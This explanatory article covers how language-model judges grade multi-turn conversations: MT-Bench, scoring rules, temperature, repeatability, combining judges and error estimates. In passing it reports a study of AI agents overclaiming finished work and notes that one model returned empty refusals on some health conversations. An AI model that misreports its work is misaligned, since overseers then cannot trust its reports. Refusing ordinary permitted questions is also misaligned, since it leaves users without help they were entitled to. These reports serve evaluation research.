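# Grading multi-turn conversations with a language model: combining the turns, repeatability and validity

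## How a model grades a conversation

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers of chat assistants often use one language model, which researchers call the judge, to grade the replies of another. The judge receives instructions and some or all of a conversation, then writes an assessment that ends with a score or verdict. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. The transcript is the conversation as it appears in the judge's input.

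The practice spread in 2023, mostly because human raters are slow and expensive, and a program that can check a multiple-choice answer cannot check a travel article, which has no single correct text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as a substitute for human raters, and found that it agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The paper's benchmark, MT-Bench, is now dated, but later procedures reuse many of its parts and it is small enough to follow from start to finish.

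### One evaluation, step by step

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Each question has two turns, and people wrote both user messages in advance. One writing question asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. The follow-up asks the model to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

The model being tested answers the first message, then receives the second message with its own first reply above it, and answers again. For example, Alpaca-13B, a small open model from early 2023, wrote an adequate blog post and then repeated it with "Aloha!" added at the start.

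GPT-4 graded the two replies in separate calls. In the first call, its input was a set of instructions, the user's question and the reply. The instructions were to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then write a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets. In the second call, the input contained both user messages and both replies, with an instruction to concentrate on the second reply. GPT-4 gave the original post 7, writing that it was relevant and accurate but short on detail. It gave the rewrite 1 because the rewrite did not follow the instruction about the letter A. Each rating is a turn-level score, which is a judge's score for one reply, whether or not the judge sees the earlier conversation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MT-Bench* entry in a database of benchmark results lists GPT-4's ratings of 34 models on the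 80 conversations.

The judge writes its explanation before the rating so that the explanation can influence the rating, since a language model produces each token based on everything before it. A small change early in the explanation can therefore lead to a different rating.

A short program then searches the judge's text for the bracketed rating. If MT-Bench's program finds none, it records −1, and anyone averaging the ratings must first remove those entries. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) could not extract about 24% of the verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a pilot experiment. The judge had reached its length limit before giving a verdict, apparently because it was repeating itself, and Ayyagari suspects that the experiment's very small reasoning allowance was the cause. Requiring a fixed output format with a separate field for the verdict almost eliminated the failures.

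An aggregation rule, such as the mean, the minimum or the share of replies that pass, then combines the scores into one. MT-Bench takes the mean of its 160 turn-level scores. Applying such a rule to the scores from one conversation gives a conversation-level score. A judge can also read the whole transcript and give a conversation-level score directly.

A single average can hide differences between turns. LMSYS, the research group behind MT-Bench, split the benchmark's scores by turn in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). GPT-4 averaged 8.96 on first turns and 9.03 on second turns. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, fell from 6.69 to 5.30, a drop that its overall score of 6.00 does not show.

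### Why the whole conversation goes into one prompt

Follow-up messages refer to earlier replies, so the judge needs those replies too. Comparing two assistants on one MT-Bench question involves two user messages and four replies. Zheng and colleagues tried splitting the turns over two prompts and putting both complete conversations into one. With the split version, GPT-4 had trouble locating the assistant's earlier reply.

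In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks for five ideas for turning famous artworks into interactive experiences for children, then for a concrete plan for "your second example". Assistant A's second example was Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and A wrote a plan for it. GPT-4, acting as judge, used assistant B's list, where the second example was the *Mona Lisa*, and declared B the winner on the mistaken grounds that A had planned the wrong one. Zheng and colleagues report that putting the complete conversations into a single prompt "significantly" reduced such errors, but they give no error rate for either design. This mistake cannot occur in the same form when a judge grades one assistant alone, because there is only one list of examples.

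A judge that grades one assistant at a time can still lack the context it needs. To study the judge's variability on single items, Ayyagari graded every MT-Bench turn in isolation, so the judge scored the second turn without the first. A judge cannot assess whether a model properly revised its previous answer if that answer is missing. Two published "MT-Bench scores" may therefore come from judges that received different text.

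### Grading formats

In pointwise grading, such as MT-Bench's 1-to-10 ratings, the judge scores one reply or transcript on its own. In pairwise grading, the judge compares two and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues expected pairwise grading to detect smaller differences, and absolute scores to shift more when a different model is the judge. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. LMSYS's 2023 leaderboard covered 28 models, which would make 378 pairs on every question. The order of the two replies can also affect the verdict, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted a win only when both runs agreed.

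Reference-guided grading gives the judge a correct or model answer to compare against, which is useful where the judge might accept a plausible mistake. In one case the question was the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One assistant answered $295, and GPT-4 approved, writing 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. When asked the same question without seeing an assistant's answer, GPT-4 correctly got 280. In a small test of ten mathematics questions, each judged twice, with the replies in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer that GPT-4 had worked out separately.

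A rubric is a written list of criteria, often phrased as yes-or-no questions. The judge can grade the criteria separately or together. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a separate call for each criterion, and the judge writes an explanation before answering true or false. One of the prompts in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) contains the full list and has the judge score each item from 1 to 5, choosing the lower score when a reply falls between two levels. A single call takes less compute, but one criterion may affect how the judge grades another. Both prompts include the conversation but have the judge grade only the last reply, so a fault in an earlier reply counts only if a criterion covers it.

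Studies combine these formats in different ways. *PersonaForge* (2026) gives the judge a reference solution, a rubric written for the particular task and four general rubrics. One of its tasks tests whether the assistant notices that two quoted interest rates, 4.35% and 3.95%, contradict each other. The judge in *ToolTurns* (2026) grades the simulated user, not the assistant. It scores a complete dialogue on seven dimensions, each from 0 to 1, and a weighted sum gives the conversation-level score. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue between two models, has Claude Opus 5 answer closed questions about an anonymized transcript instead of giving numerical ratings. A second judge, Sonnet 5, then reviews every conversation to check how much the results depend on the choice of judge.

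### Where the user's messages come from

In an evaluation with a fixed history, someone writes the earlier turns in advance and the model under test generates only the next reply. *SimulatorArena* (2025) describes this as the usual method before large language models. Every model gets the same text, which makes comparison easy, but the evaluation doesn't test how a model handles its own earlier mistakes. MT-Bench fixes only the user messages. The first reply in the history is the model's own, but the follow-up about the letter A is the same whatever the model wrote about Hawaii.

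Real users respond to the model's answers and often leave out details until they matter. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) calls MT-Bench-style tasks "episodic" because each turn adds a subtask that a judge could evaluate separately. It found that such tasks overestimate how well models do when they must piece together an incomplete request over several turns.

The alternative is a live conversation with a simulated user, a language model that writes each message in response to the last reply. In *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), the simulated user, the model under test and the judge are separate. The simulated user reports its progress towards a goal, and the judge scores every turn on a five-part rubric and decides whether the conversation reached that goal. Recruiting real people would be more natural, but *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) points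 out that it is harder to scale and reproduce. Conversations with a simulated user are not exactly repeatable either. The score may change on a second run because the simulated user wrote a different message, the model gave a different reply or the judge interpreted the conversation differently.

Since 2023, benchmarks have also added longer dialogues, finer-grained assessment and tasks in which the model uses software tools. MT-Bench can no longer separate good models well, because their scores are too close to the maximum of 10. GPT-4 led the June 2023 leaderboard with 8.99, and when Ayyagari had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade ten newer models, they averaged 9.58. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the judge and the text it received both differed.

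### Temperature

At each step a language model computes a number a_i for every token i that it could write next. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how the model turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_i = exp(a_i / T) / Σ_j exp(a_j / T)

Suppose a judge has finished its explanation and the next token, the rating, can only be "8" with a = 2, "7" with a = 1 or "9" with a = 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so about one grading in three would give a rating other than 8, even with the same explanation. At T = 0.5 the probability of "8" rises to 87%.

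As T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(a_max / T), where a_max is the largest of the numbers, turns each other token's term into exp(−(a_max − a_j) / T), which approaches zero. (If two tokens tie for first place, they share the probability.) The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software treats a setting of zero as greedy decoding, which takes the token with the largest a_i every time.

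People recommend greedy decoding for judges because it involves no random draw. Mistral AI's documentation advises a low temperature, such as zero, for "more deterministic judgments". *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) sets its judge's temperature to 0.0 for "best-effort determinism". The cautious wording is right, because the numbers a_i can themselves differ slightly on a second run. Tamba (2026) makes the same point in the title *Necessary but Not Sufficient*.

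MT-Bench sets the assistant's temperature separately from the judge's. It generates replies to writing questions at 0.7 and to mathematics questions at 0, and always runs the judge at 0.

### Repeatability and validity

Repeatability is how consistently a judge gives the same result when it grades the same text more than once. For verdicts, the simplest measure is the flip rate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it as the share of repeated gradings that differ from the most common verdict. If ten runs of a pairwise comparison give seven votes for A, two for B and one tie, the flip rate is 30%. Ayyagari uses the term for the share of *pairs* of runs that disagree. The same ten runs form 45 pairs, of which 23 disagree, so the flip rate is 51% by that definition. Figures from the two papers are not comparable without conversion.

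Kappa measures agreement between two raters after subtracting what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges that each pass 90 of 100 transcripts at random would agree on about 82 of them. At those pass rates, agreement on 82 therefore gives a kappa of 0, and agreement on 92 gives 0.56. Yagubyan found that two OpenAI judges agreed 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51, when comparing pairs of replies to 29 single questions.

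For numerical scores, researchers often report the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between the replies rather than noise in the grading. If the variance between replies is 4 and the variance from regrading is 1, the intraclass correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. If the replies are nearly equal in quality, with a variance of 0.25 between them, it drops to 0.2, even though the judge is just as consistent. By convention, a value below 0.60 counts as poor to moderate.

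Validity is how far a score measures the quality it is meant to measure, and a repeatable score can still lack it. For example, a user might ask how many days February had in 2024, and the assistant might answer 28 instead of 29. If the judge gives that reply 9 out of 10 in each of a hundred gradings, the flip rate is zero even though the score is wrong every time.

Model judges can be very repeatable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 records of AI agents' work eight times each, to establish whether the agents had admitted leaving work undone. All eight verdicts matched in 91.1% of cases. That is good evidence that a ninth verdict would usually match, but it doesn't show whether the verdicts are correct. Zheng and colleagues had earlier written that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy" after adding sample judgments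 to GPT-4's prompt. The share of comparisons in which GPT-4 gave the same verdict when the answers were swapped rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with human experts stayed about the same.

### Two invented conversations

Validity also depends on the aggregation rule, even when every turn-level score is right. Consider two invented conversations, A and B, in which a user plans a dinner with an assistant's help over five turns. In both, the user's first message mentions that one guest is allergic to nuts. In A the assistant is excellent until its fourth reply, which states that none of the guests has an allergy and proposes a walnut cake. The fifth reply, about wine, is excellent again. In B the assistant remembers the allergy and is competent and a little dull throughout. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 10:

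| Conversation | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (invented) | 9 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| B (invented) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

By the mean, A wins with 7.4 against 7.0. By the minimum, B wins with 7 against 2.

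## How published evaluations combine the turns

The dinner conversations have different winners under the mean and the minimum, and published benchmarks use both. Other evaluations grade only the last reply, score the whole transcript at once, or count how many replies or conversations pass. Most combine scores at more than one level (the criteria for a reply, the replies in a conversation, the conversations in a benchmark) and can use different rules at different levels.

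### The mean

MT-Bench averages all its turn-level scores. Every conversation has two turns, so this gives the same result as averaging each conversation first. The two methods can give different results when conversations differ in length. Suppose a ten-turn conversation scores 9 on every turn and a two-turn conversation scores 3 on both. The mean over the twelve turns is 8, but the mean over the two conversations is 6.

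### The minimum

*MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the lowest turn score as the score for the whole conversation. The benchmark has 1,388 dialogues in 13 tasks, such as recalling an earlier detail or standing by a correct answer when the user disputes it. GPT-4 wrote the dialogues, and five human annotators screened each one. At each turn, the model under test is given the earlier replies from the written dialogue instead of its own. The judge, also GPT-4, is given the dialogue up to and including the reply being graded, and is instructed to rate only that reply from 1 to 10 using guidelines for the task.

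One of their reasons is that a single failed reply can spoil a conversation whose turns depend on each other. In one task, the user describes a job in the first message and supplies the material in the next. A model was asked for a synonym of "the following word" and, instead of waiting for the word, chose "happy" itself and answered "joyful". GPT-4 rated that reply 1.

The other reason is that the fixed history contains good replies, so by the later turns a model has several examples to copy. Bai and colleagues tested this on two tasks with ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model. Its scores rose over the turns when it continued the fixed history and gradually fell when it continued its own replies. With a fixed history, copying raises the mean score, while the minimum tends to fall on an early reply, before the model has much to copy.

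The fixed history weakens the first reason, though. A model that fails on turn two is given a correct version of that turn before it writes turn three, so its failure doesn't affect the rest of the dialogue. Taking the minimum therefore accounts for damage that can't occur in the evaluation. In the two tasks about accepting or resisting a user's correction, every dialogue has two turns and only the second counts, so the minimum, the mean and the last reply's score are equal.

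Bai and colleagues also compared the rules with expert ratings. Five experts rated 100 dialogues from 1 to 10. GPT-4 agreed with them 87% of the time using the minimum and 75% using the mean, while the experts agreed with each other 80% of the time. This is the most direct evidence for the minimum, but it comes from tasks in which the turns are closely linked. The mean of several whole numbers is also often a fraction, which puts it at a disadvantage if agreement requires matching a whole-number rating. Removing the scoring guidelines lowered agreement to 77%, almost as much as switching to the mean did. The judge ran at temperature 0.6, so its scores can vary between runs, and one stray low score can set the minimum.

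### Only the last reply

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations, some of them only one message long. Any earlier messages are fixed, and the model under test answers the user's final message. Doctors wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points.

Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, reproduced the judge's prompt word for word. The judge, normally GPT-4.1, receives the conversation and one criterion, with instructions to score only the last reply. It returns an explanation and a true or false, so a rubric with twelve criteria takes twelve calls. For a criterion with negative points, "true" means that the reply has the fault. The score for the reply is then:

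score = (points for all criteria marked true) / (total positive points available)

*OPD Before RL* (2026) includes part of a rubric for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A reply earns 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for advice to text less and call more. It loses 5 for failing to recommend professional help if symptoms such as numbness develop. If these three criteria were the whole rubric, a reply with only the strain and posture instructions would score (9 − 5)/15, or about 0.27. A reply with none of this advice would score −5/15, or about −0.33.

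HealthBench averages these scores over conversations, giving each conversation equal weight, and then clips the mean to between 0 and 1. A single conversation's score can stay negative, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows the official protocol. Scores of 0.8 and −0.4 therefore average to 0.2, whereas clipping each score first would give 0.4. Clipping the mean also hides how far below zero the worst models score. On a difficult subset of 119 mental-health conversations, Flathers and colleagues report a score of 0.000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.000.

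An evaluator also has to decide how to handle missing replies. Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal in 10 of the 610 conversations that Flathers and colleagues used. They graded the refusals like any other reply, and these conversations scored near or below zero. Leaving these conversations out would have raised Claude's score from 0.620 to 0.631, above the top-ranked model, Kimi K2.6, at 0.627. However, the top five models were statistically tied.

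The HealthBench Professional benchmark adjusts each score for length because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy a criterion. *InclusionMed* (2026) applies this adjustment before averaging and clips only the final mean. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) also applies it to HealthBench Hard, the difficult subset of the original HealthBench. Its figures fit a deduction of about 7.8 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters above 2,000, with a matching bonus for shorter replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, whose replies averaged about 1,700 characters, rose from 38.59 to 41.21. KMed-31B, a medical model whose replies averaged about 4,100, ended at 25.25. The inferred deduction implies that KMed-31B scored roughly 41.7 before the adjustment, ahead of GPT-5.6-sol.

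### The worst of several attempts

HealthBench has a second measure, worst-of-k, because one wrong answer in healthcare can outweigh a great deal, according to the news site The Decoder. The model answers the same final message k times, the judge grades every attempt, and the lowest score counts. Because worst-of-k compares only alternative versions of one reply, it does not cover faults in earlier turns.

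The measure quickly becomes stricter as the number of draws, k, grows. If a model passes on 14 of 16 attempts, the chance that k random draws from those attempts all pass is (14/16)^k, which is 34% for k = 8. *CARM* (2026) used such draws on competition mathematics problems, and one model's score fell from 62.7% for two draws to 44.4% for sixteen. A model can score low because its answers vary or because it is wrong every time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which grades verdicts on medical records, therefore also reports how often all the attempts gave the same verdict, correct or not.

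### Stopping strengths from offsetting a failure

Under HealthBench's formula, good advice in a reply can offset a penalty for something unrelated. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, calls this scoring "compensatory" and instead uses a rule with a minimum threshold.

Larger penalties are one remedy. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which grades summaries of clinical research, not conversations, deducts 6 points for a fabricated citation, more than the 5 it awards for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right. But an item has 10 to 12 positive points, so a summary that met every positive criterion and invented one citation could still score 0.5.

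A stricter remedy is to let certain failures determine the rating by themselves. *Structured & Tiered Agentic Response Evaluation (STARe)* (Singh, Bhadouria and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure for eBay's shopping assistant. A judge first compares the latest reply with the earlier dialogue and looks for critical failures, such as forgotten context or an invented claim. Any such failure makes the reply "Bad". A reply without one goes to another judge, which rates it Bad, Acceptable or Excellent for the user's intent. If the rating is Excellent, a final check of qualities such as tone and structure can lower it to Acceptable. No later check can raise a rating, because Singh and colleagues wanted to ensure that "superficial strengths cannot offset fundamental functional failures".

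An evaluation can also keep failures out of the total and list them separately. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) does this so that a disqualifying error is not hidden by an average. Its total gives numerical accuracy and medical safety 1.25 times the weight of the other parts. Using equal weights changed the gap between the systems it compared only slightly, from 0.103 to 0.109 on a scale of 0 to 2.

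Evaluations often combine strict and lenient rules. CHI-Bench, one of the benchmarks in *InclusionMed*, counts a run as successful only if it passes both the workflow checks and the rubric checks. It then averages three runs per case, so a model that succeeds in one of them gets a third of the credit.

### One score for the whole transcript

A fault such as asking for the same information three times may not show in any single turn. *DynaEval* (2021) cites earlier research in which chatbots outscored people on turn-level qualities such as interestingness but scored far below them on the coherence of the whole dialogue. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023), a model trained on aggregated turn-level signals predicted human ratings of whole dialogues with voice assistants with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of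 0.73. Adding signals about the dialogue as a whole raised the score to 0.81, which suggests that turn-level signals contain much but not all of the relevant information.

*PatientAgentBench* (2026) has its judge score complete conversations between patients and health assistants on six rubrics, each from 1 to 5. Each rubric lists failures that force a score of 1 however good the rest of the conversation is, which gives a whole-transcript score some of the strictness of taking the lowest turn score. If a conversation offers little to test on a rubric, the score for that rubric defaults to 4.

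A conversation can also make a good overall impression without completing the task. In *ToolTurns*, the rankings of models by dialogue quality and by completed tasks had a correlation of only 0.23.

### The share that pass

Some evaluations set a pass mark and report the share of replies or conversations that reach it. *PatientAgentBench* counts conversations, and a conversation passes a rubric if it scores 3 or more. Since the default score is 4, a routine conversation passes a rubric even if it barely tests what the rubric measures. A high pass rate may therefore partly reflect how many easy conversations the benchmark contains.

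### Turn scores alongside whole-conversation comparisons

*TD-EVAL* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports two results instead of one combined result. It evaluates assistants that book restaurants or handle returns, which are usually judged by whether the task succeeded in the end. In the paper's main example, the user asks for an expensive Caribbean restaurant in the center of Cambridge. The database returns nothing, but the assistant says it has found one. The user then asks for European food, the conversation recovers, and it still scores 100% on the standard success measures.

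In the first part of TD-EVAL, the judge (GPT-4o by default) receives the user's message, the earlier conversation, the database result and the reply. It scores the reply from 1 to 5 on fit with the conversation, consistency with the database and compliance with the service's rules. The reply with the false Caribbean restaurant scored 2, 1 and 1.

In the second part, the judge compares two assistants' complete conversations and picks the better one or calls them equal. These results determine each assistant's Elo rating. In this system, which comes from chess, every player starts with the same number of points (here 1,000), and an unexpected win changes the ratings more than an expected one. Acikgoz and colleagues added this step because a small difference in turn averages, such as 4.2 versus 4.0, doesn't show which assistant met the user's goals or recovered from mistakes.

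The two parts rank the models differently. Among the seven models that went through both, Llama-3.1-405B was second on turn averages, with 4.39, but fifth in the whole-conversation ranking. GPT-4o-mini rose from fifth to third. Part of the difference may come from the rating system. Llama-3.1-405B won 708 comparisons and lost 718, while Mistral-Large ranks above it despite winning 659 and losing 785. Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons and the strength of the opponents, so a model with a better record over the same number of comparisons can still get a lower rating. The paper's text also gives different ratings from its table, with Mistral-Large second and Llama-3.1-405B fourth. In both versions, Llama-3.1-405B ranks lower on whole conversations than on single turns.

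Human raters assessed 90 dialogues from the study. TD-EVAL's chance-corrected agreement with the raters on whole dialogues was 0.57, compared with 0.41 for the traditional success measures.

### The dinner conversations under each rule

In conversation A, four of the five replies are excellent, but one suggests a walnut cake for a guest with a nut allergy. Conversation B is competent throughout.

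| Rule | A (invented) | B (invented) | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 7.4 | 7.0 | A |
| Last reply | 9 | 7 | A |
| Minimum | 2 | 7 | B |
| Share of replies scoring at least 7 | 80% | 100% | B |
| Share of replies scoring at least 8 | 80% | 0% | A |

The mean of the turn scores is a good measure of typical helpfulness when a user can ignore a poor reply and carry on. Someone brainstorming names for a boat, for example, loses little from one bad list. The minimum score is better for conversations in which a single reply can cause harm.

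Grading the last reply works well when an evaluator has built the history to test one thing at a known point, such as whether the assistant still takes the allergy into account when the user asks for a dessert. In conversations A and B, the last reply happens to be about wine. If both had ended one turn earlier, A would have scored 2 and B would have scored 7.

A pass rate suits a service with a defined standard, where the developer wants to know how often replies fall below it. The rate depends heavily on the pass mark, as the last two rows of the table show. With a pass mark of 7, a dangerous reply that scores 2 counts the same as a mediocre one that scores 6.

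These numbers don't determine a direct score for the whole transcript, because that score depends on the judge's instructions. If the rubric named contradicting a stated allergy as a failure, as the *PatientAgentBench* rubrics do for medical errors, A would get the lowest possible score. Without such a rule, the judge has to decide how much one bad reply out of five should count.

### Combining several judges

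Judges differ in strictness and in how widely they spread their scores. When Bai and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Qwen-72B-Chat as judge for their five best models, the order stayed the same, but the gap between first and fifth shrank from 1.48 points to 0.43. GPT-4 would therefore have more influence on the ranking in a plain average of the two judges' scores.

Flathers and colleagues averaged the scores of three judges, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with equal weight. The judges ranked 20 models almost identically, but Gemini's average score was 0.109 higher than GPT-4.1's, over six times the gap between the first and fifth models. This difference doesn't affect the ranking if every judge grades every reply, since it raises all the models' scores equally. It can change the ranking if one judge's scores are missing for some models, or if someone compares results from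 different panels of judges.

A majority vote uses only each judge's pass or fail verdict, so how generously a judge scores matters less. The vote can disagree with the mean score. If three judges give a reply 6, 6 and 9 and the pass mark is 7, the reply fails the vote even though its mean score of 7 passes.

Both methods treat good and poor judges alike and require running every judge on every conversation. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by estimating each judge's reliability while training one small evaluator, MTDEval, to replace all the judges.

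### Learning how much to trust each judge

Tang and colleagues collected about 11,000 pairs of multi-turn dialogues. Five models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) judged which dialogue in each pair was better, or whether the two were about equal, overall and on each of ten qualities.

MTDEval gives each dialogue x a quality score f(x). The actual quality may differ from that score by normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, so the probability that B is better than A is

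p = Φ((f(B) − f(A)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal, p is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as B's lead grows.

Each judge j has two reliability numbers. α_j is the probability that it picks B when B really is better, and β_j is the probability that it picks A when A really is better. Nobody tells the program which dialogue is better, so it considers both possibilities. The probability of the judges' verdicts on one pair is

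p × (probability of these verdicts if B is better) + (1 − p) × (probability of these verdicts if A is better)

Each bracket is a product with one factor per judge. For example, if B is better, a judge that picked B contributes α_j and a judge that picked A contributes 1 − α_j. The program leaves out verdicts of "equal". Training adjusts the quality scores and the reliability numbers together to maximize the probability of the verdicts on all the pairs.

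This can give a different result from a majority vote. In an invented example, one judge who is right 90% of the time picks B, and two others, each right 60% of the time, pick A. If p is 0.5, the verdicts have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if B is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if A is better. B is therefore four times as likely as A to be the better dialogue, although it lost the vote 2 to 1.

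The program can learn only from how the judges' verdicts fit with each other and with the dialogues. The product treats the judges' mistakes as independent. If four of them share a preference for flattering replies, the method will take their agreement as evidence of reliability and give the fifth judge less weight. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's biases can pass into the evaluator. The formula also gives the same probability to a solution in which every quality score is reversed and the judges are usually wrong, so only a comparison with human ratings can confirm that training found the right solution.

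MTDEval passed that test. It starts from ArmoRM, an existing model with 8 billion parameters that scores replies, and training changes only a small added component. Tang and colleagues measured how often it matched human preferences, counting ties, on four sets of paired dialogues:

| Human-rated pairs | ArmoRM | MTDEval | Best large judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xDial-IEval | 69.9% | 76.7% | 81.3% |
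| MT-Bench | 64.8% | 79.0% | 80.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 57.8% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Daily-MTD | 61.3% | 65.3% | 68.0% |

The small evaluator comes close to the best of the large judges and beats it on one set. It did less well at scoring single MT-Bench dialogues, where its correlation with human ratings was 0.59, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. When judging separate qualities, it matched human preferences slightly more often than GPT-4o on average (72.9% against 71.3%) and did much better on conversational style. But on factual accuracy it matched them only 72.3% of the time, against 85.7% for GPT-4o, which makes it a poor choice for catching a false statement in an otherwise pleasant conversation.

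It is fast because it computes a score directly instead of writing an assessment. A single rating took 0.10 seconds on two consumer graphics cards, compared with 0.41 seconds for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a judge of similar size that generates text.

Training on all five judges gave better results than training on any single judge. Removing DeepSeek-R1, the most reliable judge, lowered pairwise accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points, and adding another strong judge, o4-mini, usually raised it slightly. Neither experiment isolates the benefit of the learned reliability numbers. That would require training the same evaluator on a plain majority vote of the five judges.

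## What mathematics says about a combined score

The aggregation rules also differ in how the judge's mistakes affect the result. Suppose the judge gives reply i the score

s_i = q_i + b + e_i

where q_i is the score the reply deserves, b is a bias that shifts every score by the same amount, and e_i is a random error that changes with each grading. Assume for now that the random errors average zero, have a standard deviation of σ and are independent, so knowing one doesn't help to predict the next.

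A score for the last reply alone, or a single score for the whole transcript, contains b and one full random error, however long the conversation is. The mean of n scores also contains all of b, but its random error has a standard deviation of σ/√n, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

If the scores in the table for the dinner conversations are the deserved ones and σ = 1, the difference between the two means has a standard deviation of 0.63. A's mean is only 0.4 higher, so about one grading in four would put B ahead. Under the minimum, B leads by 5 points, and at most about one grading in a thousand would reverse the order.

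### Turns in the same conversation

Developers usually want to know how a model would do in conversations beyond the ones they graded. They learn less about this from ten turns of one conversation than from one turn from each of ten conversations, because an easy topic raises all the scores in a conversation, and an early misunderstanding can lower all the later ones.

Suppose each turn-level score has variance v, and any two scores from the same conversation have correlation r. The sum of n scores then has variance nv + n(n − 1)rv. Dividing by n² gives

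variance of the mean = (v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. Here r is an intraclass correlation for conversations, the share of the variance in turn scores that comes from differences between conversations. If r = 0, the design effect is 1 and the turns count as independent. If r = 1, the design effect is n and a whole conversation counts as one observation.

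For 100 conversations of 10 turns with r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 1,000 turns carry about as much information as 1,000/3.7 ≈ 270 independent turns. A margin of error calculated as if the turns were independent is too narrow by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9.

Longer conversations help very little. Extending each of the 100 conversations from 10 turns to 20 raises the equivalent number of independent turns from 270 to 299, whereas grading another 100 ten-turn conversations raises it to 541. With r = 0.3, 100 conversations can never be equivalent to more than 100/0.3 = 333 independent turns, however long they are.

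The formula assumes that the conversations are independent and equally long, and that distant turns are as strongly correlated as neighboring ones. When group sizes differ, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends using the mean size if they differ little, or the largest size to be cautious.

Clustered standard errors need fewer assumptions. A standard error is the standard deviation an average would have if someone repeated the whole study with a new sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version for questions that come in groups. With conversations as the groups, it is

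SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)]

where SE is the ordinary standard error, N is the number of turns and s̄ is their mean score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different turns from the same conversation. If the scores in a conversation tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When all conversations have the same length, there is a simpler method with almost the same result: average each conversation first, then compute the ordinary standard error of those averages.

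Miller's measurements come from question sets rather than conversations. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. The ratio of the two MGSM figures, 1.88, corresponds to an r of about 0.28, close to the value in the example above. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering increased the standard error by only about 10%.

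Comparing two models on the same conversations makes the result more precise, because both usually do worse on the hard ones. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item and computing the standard error of the differences. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the comparison. (Miller's text puts the reduction at a third in this case, but the paper's own formula gives a half.)

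### The claim that 42% of findings may be spurious

The blog post *The Eval That Scored Every Turn and Missed the Whole Conversation* repeats an estimate that 42% of turn-level findings may be spurious because researchers treat turns as independent. The post links to *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026), which gives the figure as 46.2% and defines it more narrowly.

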